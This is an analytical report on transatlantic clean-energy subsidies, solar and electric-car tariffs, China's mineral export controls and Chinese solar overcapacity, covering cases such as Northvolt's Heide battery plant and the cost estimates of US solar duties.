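Economists mostly advised Europe not to copy the Americans. In February 2023, Bruegel recommended that the EU not adopt local-content rules, loosen its limits on state aid or imitate American factory subsidies. Project Syndicate's *The Transatlantic Subsidies Race We Need*, by the economist Daniel Gros, said trying to out-compete the United States with similar subsidies would be "a grave mistake". But the French and German economy ministers had already called for a stronger European industrial policy, and the European Commission acted quickly.

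The European Commission's main power over subsidies is to forbid them. EU countries normally need its approval to give a company state aid, so that rich governments do not lure factories away from poorer countries. On 9 March 2023 the Commission relaxed these rules until the end of 2025 through the Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework. The European Commission's *State aid* (2023) lists the products whose manufacture governments could now subsidise: batteries, solar panels, wind turbines, heat pumps, electrolysers and carbon-capture equipment, along with their main components and raw materials. Aid to a large company was ordinarily limited to 15% of the investment and €150 million, rising to 35% and €350 million in the poorest regions.

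A government could exceed these limits through "matching aid" if there was a real risk that a company would build outside Europe. It could offer what the company would receive abroad or the amount needed to persuade it to build in Europe, whichever was lower. For example, if the United States offered €1 billion for a battery plant, but the company would save €300 million by being near its European customers, €700 million would be enough to keep the plant in Europe. The government could pay no more than that. The plant also had to be in a region eligible for development aid, or belong to a project spread over at least three countries. It had to use the cleanest available production methods, and the aid could not draw a factory from one EU country to another.

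The Net-Zero Industry Act, which took effect in June 2024, set a benchmark that by 2030 factories in the EU should be able to make at least 40% of the clean-energy equipment the EU installs each year. The act set deadlines of 9 to 18 months for factory permits and required governments to consider more than price in some of their renewable energy auctions, but it provided no new money. The benchmark measures capacity, regardless of how much a factory produces or who owns it, so a Chinese company's battery plant in Hungary counts towards it even when idle.

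In February 2025 the Commission announced the Clean Industrial Deal, a broader programme to cut emissions while keeping heavy industry in Europe. The accompanying state-aid rules followed in June and run until the end of 2030. They replaced the temporary framework, kept a form of matching aid and let governments subsidise electricity for heavy users. A government can pay up to half the wholesale price on up to half of a company's consumption, but the company must still pay at least €50 per megawatt-hour for the subsidised electricity. These subsidies address high energy prices, which Landais and colleagues considered a bigger problem for European industry than the Inflation Reduction Act. They cite research finding that when a country's energy prices fall by 10% relative to another's, foreign investment rises by 3%, mostly in energy-intensive industries.

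### Which countries could afford to compete

The new rules allowed governments to spend, but only from their own budgets. In September 2022 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had proposed a European fund that could have helped poorer members. By early 2024 EU governments had reduced it to €1.5 billion of new money, all for defence. Eunews (2024) criticised the approach to green investment for still favouring states with more resources of their own.

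Germany and France had dominated state aid under the earlier crisis rules. By January 2023 the Commission had approved about €672 billion, mostly to deal with energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Germany accounted for 53% of it and France for 24%, although they produce about a quarter and a sixth of the EU's economic output. Governments spent much less than the approved amounts. The table shows figures from Landais and colleagues for the first months after the Commission relaxed the rules, compared with the size of each economy.

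| | State aid, March to June 2023 | As a share of 2023 GDP | Included in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €8.6 billion | 0.30% | €2.9 billion for a semiconductor plant |
| Germany | €6.3 billion | 0.15% | €4.35 billion to compensate coal companies for closing |
| Spain | €3.5 billion | 0.23% | €837 million for battery manufacturing |

Four months is a short period, and much of this money was unrelated to the American law. But the figures give some support to Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, who said in January 2024 that other countries were paying sums comparable to Germany's in relative terms. In *Statement by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the approval of two State aid measures*, she added that the Commission had approved factory-aid schemes worth €9.1 billion in seven countries, including Hungary and Slovakia.

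A subsidy's size relative to GDP matters less when countries are bidding for a single factory, which costs about as much to subsidise in Slovakia as in Germany. The €902 million that Germany offered for one battery plant was about 0.02% of Germany's GDP but would have been about 0.7% of Slovakia's.

### The battery plant at Heide

That plant was the first to receive matching aid. Northvolt, a Swedish company that hoped to compete with Asian battery makers, announced in March 2022 that it would build the plant at Heide, near Germany's North Sea coast. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act five months later, and Northvolt began to consider building in America first. Agence Europe's *European Commission approves an initial German “matching aid” of €902 million* reports that Vestager said the investment would have gone to the United States if Europe had not acted, according to Northvolt's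 internal documents.

Germany offered a grant of €700 million and a guarantee of €202 million. Under the ordinary limit for a region like Heide, it could have given only about €200 million. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said the American offer was higher. Northvolt's Heide plant was meant to make 60 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year. In America, a plant with that output would have earned $2.7 billion a year from the 45X credit alone, at $45 per kilowatt-hour for cells and modules, until the credit began to shrink in 2030. But Northvolt did not expect to reach full production until 2029, and it would have received the credit only for batteries it made and sold.

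Germany took its largest risk before Northvolt had made anything at Heide. In October 2023 its state development bank put €600 million into a Northvolt convertible bond, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The federal and state governments together covered the risk. Deutscher Bundestag's *Northvolt-Wandelanleihe* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament, explains how the government judged the investment. The accounting firm PwC ran 20,000 simulations of Northvolt's future value, and the company failed to repay in full in only 14% of them. PwC used data from a group of listed companies to estimate how much that value might fluctuate. The simulations were based on a business plan in which Northvolt would become one of the world's ten largest battery makers within three or four years.

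Northvolt's first factory, at Skellefteå in northern Sweden, made only a small fraction of the batteries it was designed to make, and in June 2024 BMW cancelled an order worth about €2 billion. The company sought bankruptcy protection in the United States that November and went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025. The German government blames unforeseeable outside events, such as the crisis at a major customer. This is only partly convincing, since PwC had told the government about the production problems in Sweden. In the government's defence, more than 30 private investors, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, had bought the bond on the same terms.

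The cell factory at Heide was never built. Jendrischik (2026), in *Batteriezellfabrik in Kiel*, reports that Lyten, an American battery company, had agreed on a price of about €60 million for the site but had not signed a contract by mid-November 2026. Lyten plans to create about 1,000 jobs at first, a third of the number Northvolt promised. Some of the bond money is going back to the federal and state governments, but three opposition parties in the state parliament estimate the damage at about €200 million.

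If Northvolt had built in America and had the same trouble making batteries, federal taxpayers would have paid it little through the 45X credit. State governments might still have lost money, since they often offer their own grants and tax breaks.

### Whether the contest added factories or moved them

Matching aid was a poor way to increase the world's supply of batteries. Germany could give it only because Northvolt was otherwise likely to build the plant in the United States. If so, the aid would have moved the factory from the United States to Germany. If Northvolt was bluffing, Germany had offered €902 million for a factory it would have got anyway. The world would have had no more batteries in either case. Germany might still have gained jobs and a more secure supply, and batteries made with the region's wind power might have caused fewer emissions than American ones.

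Other subsidies on both sides could add capacity, because they also went to companies that might not otherwise have built anywhere. If the fivefold rise in American factory spending had consisted entirely of investment relocated from Europe, European factories would have lost a great deal of investment, which economists did not expect.

Landais and colleagues estimated the effect with a model of trade between countries and industries. They represented the American law as a subsidy, funded by American taxpayers, that lowers prices in certain industries, then calculated where buyers and producers would move in response. They estimated that over five to ten years, national income would fall by 0.004% in France, by 0.001% in the EU as a whole and not at all in Germany. Another team used the same model but assumed that the law would make American industry more productive and the rest of the world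 less so. That team estimated a loss of 0.2% of EU output, which is much larger but still small.

These results are less reassuring about factories than they look, because the first model leaves out new investment, and the dispute was largely about where companies would build their next plants. A country could also lose most of its planned battery factories with little effect on its national income.

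Landais and colleagues therefore looked at batteries separately. They cite an estimate that only about 2.5 million batteries a year could meet the American mineral rules by 2027, probably less than half of what the US car market would need. They did not expect production to leave Europe on a large scale, since most batteries would not earn the buyer's credit. But the factory credit had no mineral rule, and that credit mattered most to a company choosing where to build.

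Bruegel found that American and European green subsidies were similar in size, except in renewable power, where Europe's were far larger. American subsidies were simpler and paid for mass production, while European support was split among many programmes and concentrated on new technology. A company could calculate its American credit on a single sheet of paper, whereas Northvolt waited until January 2024 for the European Commission to approve its German aid.

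Supporters of the contest can argue that it raised the return on clean-energy factories everywhere, because a company that expects governments to bid for its plants can afford to build more of them. Bruegel expected the reorganisation of supply chains to slow the shift to clean energy at first, but thought that cheaper technology would outweigh this in the longer run. How much cheaper the technology becomes depends on how much manufacturers learn from the extra production. Bruegel's *Sparking Europe's New Industrial Revolution* (2023) cites a study that found subsidies would be as efficient as a carbon tax only if this learning was considerable.

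The argument that subsidies funded duplicate plants is strongest for batteries. By 2024 the world's factories could make far more batteries than customers were buying, so another plant in Germany or Tennessee was more likely to take sales from an existing one than to put more electric cars on the road. Habeck himself warned that a subsidy race would raise costs for both sides. The European battery maker Northvolt failed, and so did Norway's Morrow, which went bankrupt in May 2026, according to Evertiq's *Lyten selected as preferred bidder for Morrow Batteries* (2026). Lyten, the preferred bidder for Morrow, now owns Northvolt's former factory in Skellefteå. Evertiq's *Lyten söker partner för katodtillverkning i Skellefteå* (2026) reports that Lyten imports its cathode material, one of the most valuable parts of a battery, from Asia. Duplicate plants may therefore still depend on Asian suppliers.

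The contest probably added some factories, mainly in the United States, and made the competition for large battery plants more expensive. There is little evidence that it moved much European industry to the United States, or that Europe's matching offers increased the amount of clean energy in the world.

### Europe after the American repeal

Europe did not cut back its subsidies after Congress repealed many of the American credits in July 2025. The Commission had extended its relaxed state-aid rules to 2030 only nine days before Trump signed the act, and it left them in place. This suggests that American subsidies were not the main reason for European ones, but the evidence is imperfect because Congress kept the factory credit for batteries and solar panels, the subsidy that had most worried European industry.

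Meanwhile, the transatlantic dispute moved to tariffs. EUbusiness's *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU formally adopted the tariff commitments it had made to the United States in 2025. By then, European officials justified industrial support mainly by pointing to competition from China, whose electric cars already faced extra EU duties.

In March 2026 the Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act, which would give European-made goods an advantage in some public purchasing, subsidy schemes and clean-energy auctions. Medinilla and Gomà, in *What place for trade partners in the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act?*, describe two kinds of condition, one on where a product is made and one on how much carbon its production emits. The conditions vary by product and could become stricter over time. They would cover less than 10% of the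 EU market for steel, cement and aluminium but more than 80% of the market for electric cars, where public support is much more common. In late November 2026 the act was still a proposal.

Three years after Bruegel advised against local-content rules, the EU was debating its own. Its partners raised much the same objection that Europe had made to the Inflation Reduction Act. The debate has centred on how to treat Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, which sell many cars and car parts to Europe. Medinilla and Gomà are more concerned about developing countries that hope to build clean industries, because the rules could discourage investment in the suppliers Europe needs if it is to depend less on China.

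## What tariffs, duties and mineral export controls cost

A subsidy and a tariff can both keep a domestic solar factory open. A subsidy covers part of the factory's costs with taxpayers' money so it can sell panels for less, while a tariff makes imported panels more expensive, so buyers pay more and install fewer. The United States has repeatedly taxed imported solar panels since 2012, and in 2024 the United States, the EU and Canada imposed high duties on Chinese electric cars. China has restricted exports of minerals and know-how that foreign manufacturers need. Economists have measured the cost of the solar tariffs fairly thoroughly but have much less evidence on cars and minerals.

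### How solar duties work

An antidumping duty is a tax on goods that a company sells abroad for less than their fair price. If the fair price of a panel is $1.00 and the exporter charges $0.80, the duty is 25% of the export price. A countervailing duty offsets a subsidy. If the exporter's government subsidized the same panel by $0.10, the duty is 12.5%. The US Commerce Department calculates these rates, but a separate agency, the International Trade Commission, must first find that the imports have injured American producers or threaten to.

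Commerce has considerable discretion over the fair price. It does not accept Chinese prices as market prices, so it uses costs in another country, such as Thailand, to estimate what a Chinese panel should cost. If a company does not answer its questions, Commerce makes unfavourable assumptions. A duty of 250% is therefore often a penalty for not cooperating and a poor measure of how large the subsidy was.

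The president can also impose a safeguard tariff, which does not require a finding of unfair trade. ACORE's *The Suniva Trade Case* (2017) explains that the law allows temporary relief when a rise in imports seriously injures an American industry.

### How production moved

SolarWorld, a German-owned company with a factory in Oregon, asked for duties on Chinese panels in October 2011. A year later, the Commerce Department set antidumping rates of 18% to 250% and countervailing rates of about 15%, according to Houde and Wang's *The Incidence of the U.S.-China Solar Trade War* (2024). The table shows what happened after this round of duties and each later one.

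| Year | What the United States taxed | How manufacturers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Panels with Chinese cells | Used cells from Taiwan |
| 2014 | Panels assembled in China, or with Chinese or Taiwanese cells | Built factories in South-East Asia |
| 2018 | Cells and panels from nearly all major exporters | Assembled panels in the United States from imported cells |
| 2025 | Cells and panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam | Shipped more from India, Indonesia and Laos |
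| 2026 | Cells from India, Indonesia and Laos | Too early to tell |

The 2012 duties raised less than $10 million in the first two fiscal years, according to customs records that Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues obtained under the Freedom of Information Act for *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (2026). After Commerce closed the Taiwanese loophole, collections reached about $610 million in fiscal 2016, then fell below $60 million the next year.

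Chinese manufacturers made 5% of their panels outside China in 2012 and 20% in 2019. They might have moved anyway to save on wages, so Gerarden and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had their own US duty rates, mostly because they sold to America, with companies that had no such rates. The companies exposed to the duties moved much more production abroad.

The safeguard tariff of 2018 was harder to avoid. It started at 30% and fell by 5 percentage points a year, and President Biden later extended it to 2026. A separate 25% tariff covered a wide range of Chinese goods, including panels. But the first 2.5 gigawatts of cells imported each year were exempt from the safeguard, so foreign companies opened American plants that assembled panels from imported cells. American production of cells, and of the thin silicon wafers used to make them, did not increase. The companies that had made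 panels in America before the tariffs mostly kept shrinking. SolarWorld's German parent had gone bankrupt in 2017, before the tariffs took effect.

In 2022 Commerce began investigating whether Chinese companies were using South-East Asian factories to evade the older duties. Solar developers warned that the investigation would halt their projects, and Biden suspended any resulting duties for two years. American manufacturers then filed a new case against the South-East Asian producers. PVTIME's *Up to 3403.96%! US Imposes Massive Tariffs on Southeast Asian Solar Cells* (2025) lists the American company First Solar and South Korea's Hanwha Q CELLS among the petitioners. Commerce set antidumping rates from zero to 271%, and a countervailing duty of 3,403.96% on Cambodian companies that had stopped cooperating. According to Mercom (2025), it also found that some of the subsidies came from China,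 and this was one of the first times it had penalised exporters for a third country's support.

The next case took a little over a year. *US finalises AD/CVD duties on solar cell imports* (Ojha, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Commerce set combined rates of 249% for India, up to 268% for Indonesia and up to 219% for Laos. The International Trade Commission approved the duties in October. *Solar imports from India, Indonesia, Laos injured US manufacturers* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the American manufacturers as saying that the decision closed a "route that many Chinese-owned companies" had used. But the duties also cover Indian companies such as Mundra Solar, an Adani group company that competes with Chinese manufacturers. India is one of the few countries building a large solar industry outside China, so it is an odd target for a policy meant to reduce dependence on China.

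### Prices, installations and jobs

Gerarden and colleagues compared panel prices in the United States with prices in nine other markets. American prices rose by about 10% relative to the others after the 2014 duties and by about 20% after the 2018 tariffs. They then modeled the American market to estimate what would have happened between 2014 and 2020 without the tariffs.

| | Estimated effect of the tariffs, 2014 to 2020 |
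|---|---|
| Buyers of solar panels | −$6.9 billion |
| Manufacturers with US factories | +$1.6 billion |
| Tariff revenue | +$4.2 billion |
| Government savings on solar tax credits | +$10.1 billion |
| Benefits of cleaner air in the United States | −$27.8 billion |
| Benefits to the world's climate | −$120.5 billion |
| Factory work | +106,000 job-years |
| Installation work | −434,000 job-years |

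Excluding climate effects, the United States lost $18.8 billion. It would have lost $23.8 billion if manufacturers had been unable to move production, so the avoidance that frustrated American petitioners also reduced the loss. Americans lost four job-years (one job for one year) of installation work for each job-year of factory work they gained, because every panel needs an installer but most panels still came from abroad.

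The climate loss is by far the largest figure and the least certain. Gerarden and colleagues valued carbon dioxide at $190 per tonne, so the loss equals about 630 million tonnes over the life of the panels Americans did not buy, or somewhat more than a tenth of annual US emissions. They regard this as an upper limit because it assumes that nobody else installed those panels. Chinese exports to other large markets did not jump after the 2018 tariffs, which supports the assumption, but some of the panels may have stayed in China.

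Houde and Wang studied home solar systems between 2012 and 2018 and reached similar conclusions with different data. In their main estimate, demand would have been 24.7% higher without the antidumping and countervailing duties. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that Chinese companies paid the official rates in full, which customs records contradict. They also found that each dollar of duty raised the final price of a system by $1.16, because installers and manufacturers with few competitors added their own margin to the tax.

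The industry's own figures are similar. SEIA's *Study* (2019), from the main American solar lobby, put the loss from the safeguard tariffs at 62,000 jobs and 10.5 gigawatts of solar power by 2021. SEIA had an obvious interest in a large number, but Gerarden and colleagues' model, which covers a longer period and more tariffs, gives an average net loss of about 47,000 jobs a year.

These studies do not test the best argument for tariffs, which is that a new industry may need protection while it learns. Gerarden and colleagues' model leaves out learning from experience, and their data end in 2020, before the tax credit for factory output. However, after eight years of duties the United States made hardly any more cells or wafers than before, so the tariffs alone did not bring the recovery that supporters of rivalry would expect.

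### What global supply chains saved

The American tariffs still let in most of the panels that buyers wanted. Helveston, He and Davidson (2022), in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, estimated the cost of a much more complete separation, in which each country gradually stops benefiting from what other countries learn. Their model is an extended learning curve:

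ln *p* = ln *α* + *β* ln *q* + *γ* ln *s*

Here *p* is the price of panels in a country, *q* is the total capacity installed so far and *s* is the price of polysilicon, the main raw material. *α* is a starting level for each country, and *β* and *γ* measure how strongly *p* responds to *q* and *s*. The learning rate is 1 − 2^*β*. Using prices from 2006 to 2020, Helveston and colleagues found learning rates of 20% in Germany, 26% in the United States and 33% in China.

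In the national scenario, they counted less of the capacity installed abroad as experience each year. A gigawatt installed abroad adds 0.9 gigawatts to a country's *q* in the first year, 0.8 in the second and nothing by the tenth. Panels become cheaper in this scenario too, but more slowly.

| | 2020 price per kilowatt, global learning | 2020 price per kilowatt, national learning | Savings from global supply chains, 2008 to 2020 |
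|---|---|---|---|
| China | $250 | $387 | $36 billion |
| Germany | $357 | $652 | $7 billion |
| United States | $424 | $877 | $24 billion |

The savings total $67 billion, with an uncertainty range of $50 billion to $84 billion. China saved the most in dollars because it installed the most. Prices would have risen most in the United States, where they would have more than doubled.

Helveston and colleagues also ran the model forward from 2020. If countries kept installing panels at their recent pace, prices in 2030 would be about 20% higher under national learning. With faster growth to meet climate goals, they would be 25% to 30% higher. The effect is smaller than in the past, as expected for a mature technology. The original article gave a range of 20% to 25%, which people still quote. It assumed that the United States would install 628 gigawatts by 2030 in the faster scenario, but the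 correct figure was 411. Fewer domestic installations mean less learning and smaller price reductions under national learning, so the May 2023 correction raised the American figure to 30%.

The model's main weakness, which learning rates in general share, is that it attributes to experience price falls that partly had other causes, such as Chinese subsidies and bigger factories. Helveston and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated the savings if American and German factories serving their home markets could have become as efficient as Chinese ones. They probably underestimated other costs, because they assumed that countries could move whole supply chains home for free. The model also assumes that each country would install just as many panels at the higher price, so it leaves out the fall in installations that higher prices would have caused.

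Gerarden and colleagues found some indirect evidence that learning crossed borders. They tested whether a country's costs fall relative to other countries' as its own industry grows, and found no clear effect in their most credible estimates. This is the expected result if improvements in one country soon reach the others.

### From the price of a panel to the price of power

Panels make up only 20% to 40% of the cost of most solar installations. The rest goes on land, frames, wiring, labour, permits and connection to the grid. A tariff on panels leaves most of those other costs unchanged.

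Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million, including $30 million for panels, and the government puts a 50% tariff on panels from every country. Gerarden and colleagues found that after 2018 the percentage rise in panel prices was about two-thirds of the rise in tariffs, because foreign manufacturers absorbed some of the cost. The panels would then cost about $40 million and the farm $110 million. In general:

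rise in the farm's cost = panels' share of cost × tariff × share passed on = 0.30 × 50% × 0.67 ≈ 10%

If building and financing the farm make up 85% of the lifetime cost of its electricity, and maintenance the rest, a 50% tariff raises the cost of the electricity by about 8.5%.

Tariffs can still raise costs substantially when they accumulate. In 2025, panels sold for roughly 27 cents per watt in the United States and 10 cents in much of the rest of the world. That 17-cent gap adds about 15% to 20% to the cost of a large American solar farm.

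The estimates of lost installations may be too high. Gerarden and colleagues' preferred figure implies that a 20% rise in panel prices cuts purchases by about 23%, even though it makes a typical solar farm only 6% more expensive. Developers might react that strongly where solar power is only slightly cheaper than natural gas. But the estimate may also include other reasons why Americans bought more solar power in a decade when panel prices were falling. If so, the tariffs prevented fewer installations, and added less carbon to the atmosphere, than the model suggests.

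### Duties on electric cars

In May 2024 Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese electric cars would rise from 25% to 100%, on top of the ordinary 2.5%. The law he used did not require him to calculate a subsidy. Hardly any Chinese cars were on sale in the United States, so the tariff did not visibly raise prices, but it prevents Americans from buying the cheap electric cars available elsewhere. A rule issued in January 2025 would keep most Chinese cars out even without the tariff, because it bans cars with Chinese internet-connected software starting with the 2027 model year.

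The EU investigated individual companies and in October 2024 imposed countervailing duties for five years, in addition to its ordinary 10%.

| Manufacturer | EU countervailing duty |
|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 7.8% |
| BYD | 17.0% |
| Geely | 18.8% |
| Other companies that cooperated | 20.7% |
| SAIC, and companies that did not cooperate | 35.3% |

A BYD car worth €20,000 at the border costs €25,400 after both EU duties, and a SAIC car of the same value costs €29,060. In the United States, either car would cost the equivalent of €40,500. The European duties were meant to cancel a subsidy while still allowing the companies to compete, and several did compete. BYD's European sales more than tripled in 2025. It sold more plug-in hybrids, which the duties did not cover, and was building a factory in Hungary. A switch from fully electric cars to plug-in hybrids is bad for the climate,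 since many owners drive the hybrids largely on petrol.

Germany, whose car makers sell heavily in China, voted against the duties. China responded to the duties with its own on European brandy, pork and dairy products. In April 2025 the EU and China agreed to explore minimum prices as an alternative. Under such an arrangement, an exporter promises not to sell below a set price and the EU waives its countervailing duty. The European Commission published guidance for these offers in January 2026, and the next month it accepted Volkswagen's offer for the Cupra Tavascan, an electric car built in China.

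Replacing a duty with a minimum price does not necessarily help buyers. Suppose a 20.7% duty raises the price of a €20,000 car to €24,140. If the manufacturer instead promises to charge at least €24,140, the buyer pays the same, but the manufacturer keeps the €4,140 that would have gone to the EU. The EU tried minimum prices with Chinese solar panels between 2013 and 2018. Production costs fell faster than the minimum price, so Europeans paid more than the world price.

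Canada followed the United States in October 2024 by imposing a 100% surtax on Chinese electric cars. China retaliated in 2025 with high duties on Canadian canola, peas, pork and seafood, so prairie farmers bore the cost of protecting car workers in Ontario. By then the Trump administration was taxing Canadian cars too, and Canada had less reason to match US policy. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed in Beijing to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at the ordinary tariff of 6.1%, and China agreed to cut its duties on canola seed. The quota is less than 3% of the Canadian car market, so it will do little to cut emissions unless it grows or forces other manufacturers to lower their prices.

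### China's export controls

A tariff raises the price of a product, while an export control can prevent buyers from getting it at all. A Chinese exporter of a controlled mineral has to tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use it and for what, and the ministry can approve, refuse or delay the export. The table lists the controls that matter most for clean energy.

| Announced | What China controlled | Position in early December 2026 |
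|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Licence required |
| October 2023 | Battery-grade graphite | Licence required |
| December 2024 | Sales to the United States: gallium, germanium and antimony banned, graphite checked more strictly | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths | Licence required |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, advanced batteries and graphite materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

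China's 2023 controls on gallium and germanium were aimed mainly at the chip industry, and ordinary solar panels need neither metal. Graphite matters more to clean energy, because nearly every lithium-ion battery contains it and China refines most of the world's supply. In July 2025 China also restricted exports of the technology for making the cathodes of lithium iron phosphate batteries, the cheap type used in most Chinese electric cars. Busby and colleagues had hoped American companies would learn from Chinese battery makers through licences, and the restriction makes that harder.

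The rare earth controls of April 2025 did the most immediate damage. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which help the magnets in electric motors and wind turbines withstand heat. China was slow to issue export licences, and within weeks Ford had to stop making its Explorer in Chicago for lack of magnets. Suzuki halted production of a small car in Japan. These were mainly petrol and hybrid cars, which use such magnets in many small motors, so it is hard to say whether the shortage raised or lowered emissions. No one has produced an estimate for the mineral controls comparable to those for solar tariffs.

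In October 2025 China extended its export controls to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, it suspended the new rules for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by only two months while the two sides negotiated a broader deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). On 24 November, the week after Trump and Xi met, China also extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese state media report, quotes a trade researcher who called that extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

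A manufacturer planning a battery factory would be unlikely to see it that way, because it has no assurance of supplies beyond January. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that neither extension affected the licences for dysprosium and terbium.

### Paying for security

China's export controls are the best evidence for people who want the West to buy clean-energy equipment and materials from more countries, even at a higher price. They see the extra cost as an insurance premium. Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on an imported product and faces a 5% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $20 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the country could sensibly pay up to 10% more for a supplier that removed the risk, and somewhat more if it is averse to risk. Private companies will buy too little of this insurance because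 each ignores what its shutdown would cost its suppliers and customers.

The argument for paying more for a secure supply is much stronger for magnets than for solar panels. An electric car's motor might contain $100 to $200 worth of magnets, so paying double for them would add well under 1% to the price of the car, whereas a missing magnet stops the assembly line. Panels are a large part of a solar farm's cost. If China stopped selling them, countries would build fewer new farms, but existing ones would keep producing electricity for decades, which is very different from losing a supply of oil or gas. A premium of 10% might be reasonable for panels, but Americans were paying well over 100% more than the world price in 2025.

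Tariffs are also an unreliable way to diversify supply. Gerarden and colleagues concluded that moving production from China to South-East Asia did little for national security, since largely the same companies were producing in new places. Many of those factories also bought their wafers from China. A guaranteed price does more to create an independent supplier. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a large stake in MP Materials, which runs America's only big rare earth mine, and promised it at least $110 per kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the market price.

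Security measures can also provoke the shortages they are supposed to prevent. China announced its ban on gallium and germanium sales a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and it announced export licences for rare earths two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Earlier, China had responded to US solar duties by retaliating against American polysilicon producers.

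### Forced labour and political support

Some restrictions are meant to keep out goods made with forced labour, a purpose that estimates of consumer costs can't account for. In 2021 factories in Xinjiang made nearly half of the world's solar-grade polysilicon, and researchers found evidence that the region's industry used the forced labour of Uyghurs and other minorities. This may be part of the reason some panels are cheap. Since June 2022 a US law has presumed that anything made with materials from Xinjiang involves forced labour, and has blocked its import unless the importer can prove otherwise. Customs officers have detained thousands of shipments of solar equipment under this law.

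The law does not justify tariffs, because a tariff taxes a panel equally whether or not it was made with forced labour. Helveston and colleagues suggest that a reliable system for tracing materials could remove the ethical reason for making panels at home, but such a system depends on inspections that are very difficult to carry out in Xinjiang. Manufacturers can also send traceable panels to America and sell the others elsewhere. If they do, the law keeps American buyers from taking part in the abuse but does not end it.

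A government might also accept higher prices because protection wins political support for climate policy. Factory workers are concentrated in a few places and have unions and local politicians to speak for them, while installers are scattered. If a large climate law could pass only with tariffs on panels, the tariffs could be worth it, since a 10% increase in the cost of solar farms does less harm than having no climate policy.

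So far there is little sign of such a bargain. In 2025 Congress kept the credit for solar factories and cut short the one for solar farms, so the political support that protection had built helped the factories. If a government needs domestic factories to hold a coalition together, subsidies look like a better way to get them than tariffs. Gerarden and colleagues modelled replacing the tariffs with a credit of 7 cents per watt for American panels, like the one Congress passed in 2022. It would have added 59,000 job-years in factories and 6,000 in installation between 2014 and 2020, at a net cost to the government of about $500 million. Spending the same money on panels from any country would have brought nearly three times the environmental benefit, but it would not have created factories for members of Congress to defend.

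## Whether Chinese overcapacity cut global emissions

The United States keeps out most Chinese solar panels, but most other countries buy them, often for less than they cost to make. Chinese companies charge so little partly because of overcapacity, meaning that China has more factories than it can keep busy at prices that cover their costs. American and European officials usually treat overcapacity as a trade problem, but it may have helped the climate if low prices led people to install equipment they would not otherwise have bought.

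### Why China built too many factories

Rhodium Group attributes China's manufacturing boom to sustained government support and policies that created a large domestic market. Much of the support was cheap land and loans from local governments. These governments receive part of the value-added tax on goods made in their area, so they have a reason to want their own solar factory even if the next province already has several. Each new factory lowers the prices that all the others can charge, but the officials who approve it can ignore that effect. In April 2026 even the state broadcaster criticised the investments and special treatment that local governments had given to electric-car makers, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 30 April 2026* (2026).

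High prices set off the last wave of solar investment. In 2022 polysilicon sold for about 300 yuan per kilogram, several times its 2020 price, and companies rushed to build plants. Many opened after the shortage had ended. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports that the price of polysilicon has since fallen below its average production cost. According to an AI-generated digest on the same page, the price was 30 to 32 yuan in late July 2026, and the solar industry was using 40% to 60% of its capacity.

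Companies can lose money for years and still have a reason to keep producing. Suppose a panel costs 10 cents per watt in materials, power and wages, and the company owes another 3 cents per watt on its factory loan. If the market price is 11 cents, the company loses 2 cents on every watt it sells. If it shuts the factory, it loses 3 cents for each watt it would have made. So it keeps producing, as do its competitors, and the price drifts down towards the cash cost of 10 cents. The manufacturer TCL Zhonghuan wrote in its report for the third quarter of 2026 that prices were "fluctuating narrowly around cash costs".

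All the manufacturers would gain if some closed, but each would prefer the others to do it. This is another collective-action problem. Companies with plenty of cash can hold out for a long time. Daqo, a large polysilicon producer, lost about 2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) in the first nine months of 2026 but raised its output by 72.5%, according to *硅料首份三季报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. At the end of July the industry had about 522,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, more than four months of production.

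### Beijing's campaign against price wars

Chinese officials call such self-defeating competition "involution", and they have campaigned against it since mid-2025. On 1 April 2026 the government stopped refunding tax on solar exports. That summer regulators tightened limits on factories' energy use, which should force out the least efficient factories. They also issued common rules for calculating costs so that inspectors can tell when a company is selling at a loss. In August eight large polysilicon producers promised not to sell below cost, as calculated under an industry standard, even when bidding for contracts (Zhang 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). In many countries such a promise among competitors might break price-fixing laws.

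The campaign has had some effect. According to Rhodium Group, investment in Chinese clean-technology factories has fallen by nearly 70% from its 2023 peak, and polysilicon producers planned to cut output by about 13% in October 2026. But buyers have not accepted much higher prices. *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), by SMM, a Shanghai firm that tracks metal and solar prices, found no broad recovery in panel prices outside China in the third quarter, although manufacturers had become less willing to cut them. If Beijing succeeds, the industry will be healthier and foreign buyers will pay more.

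### Prices and losses

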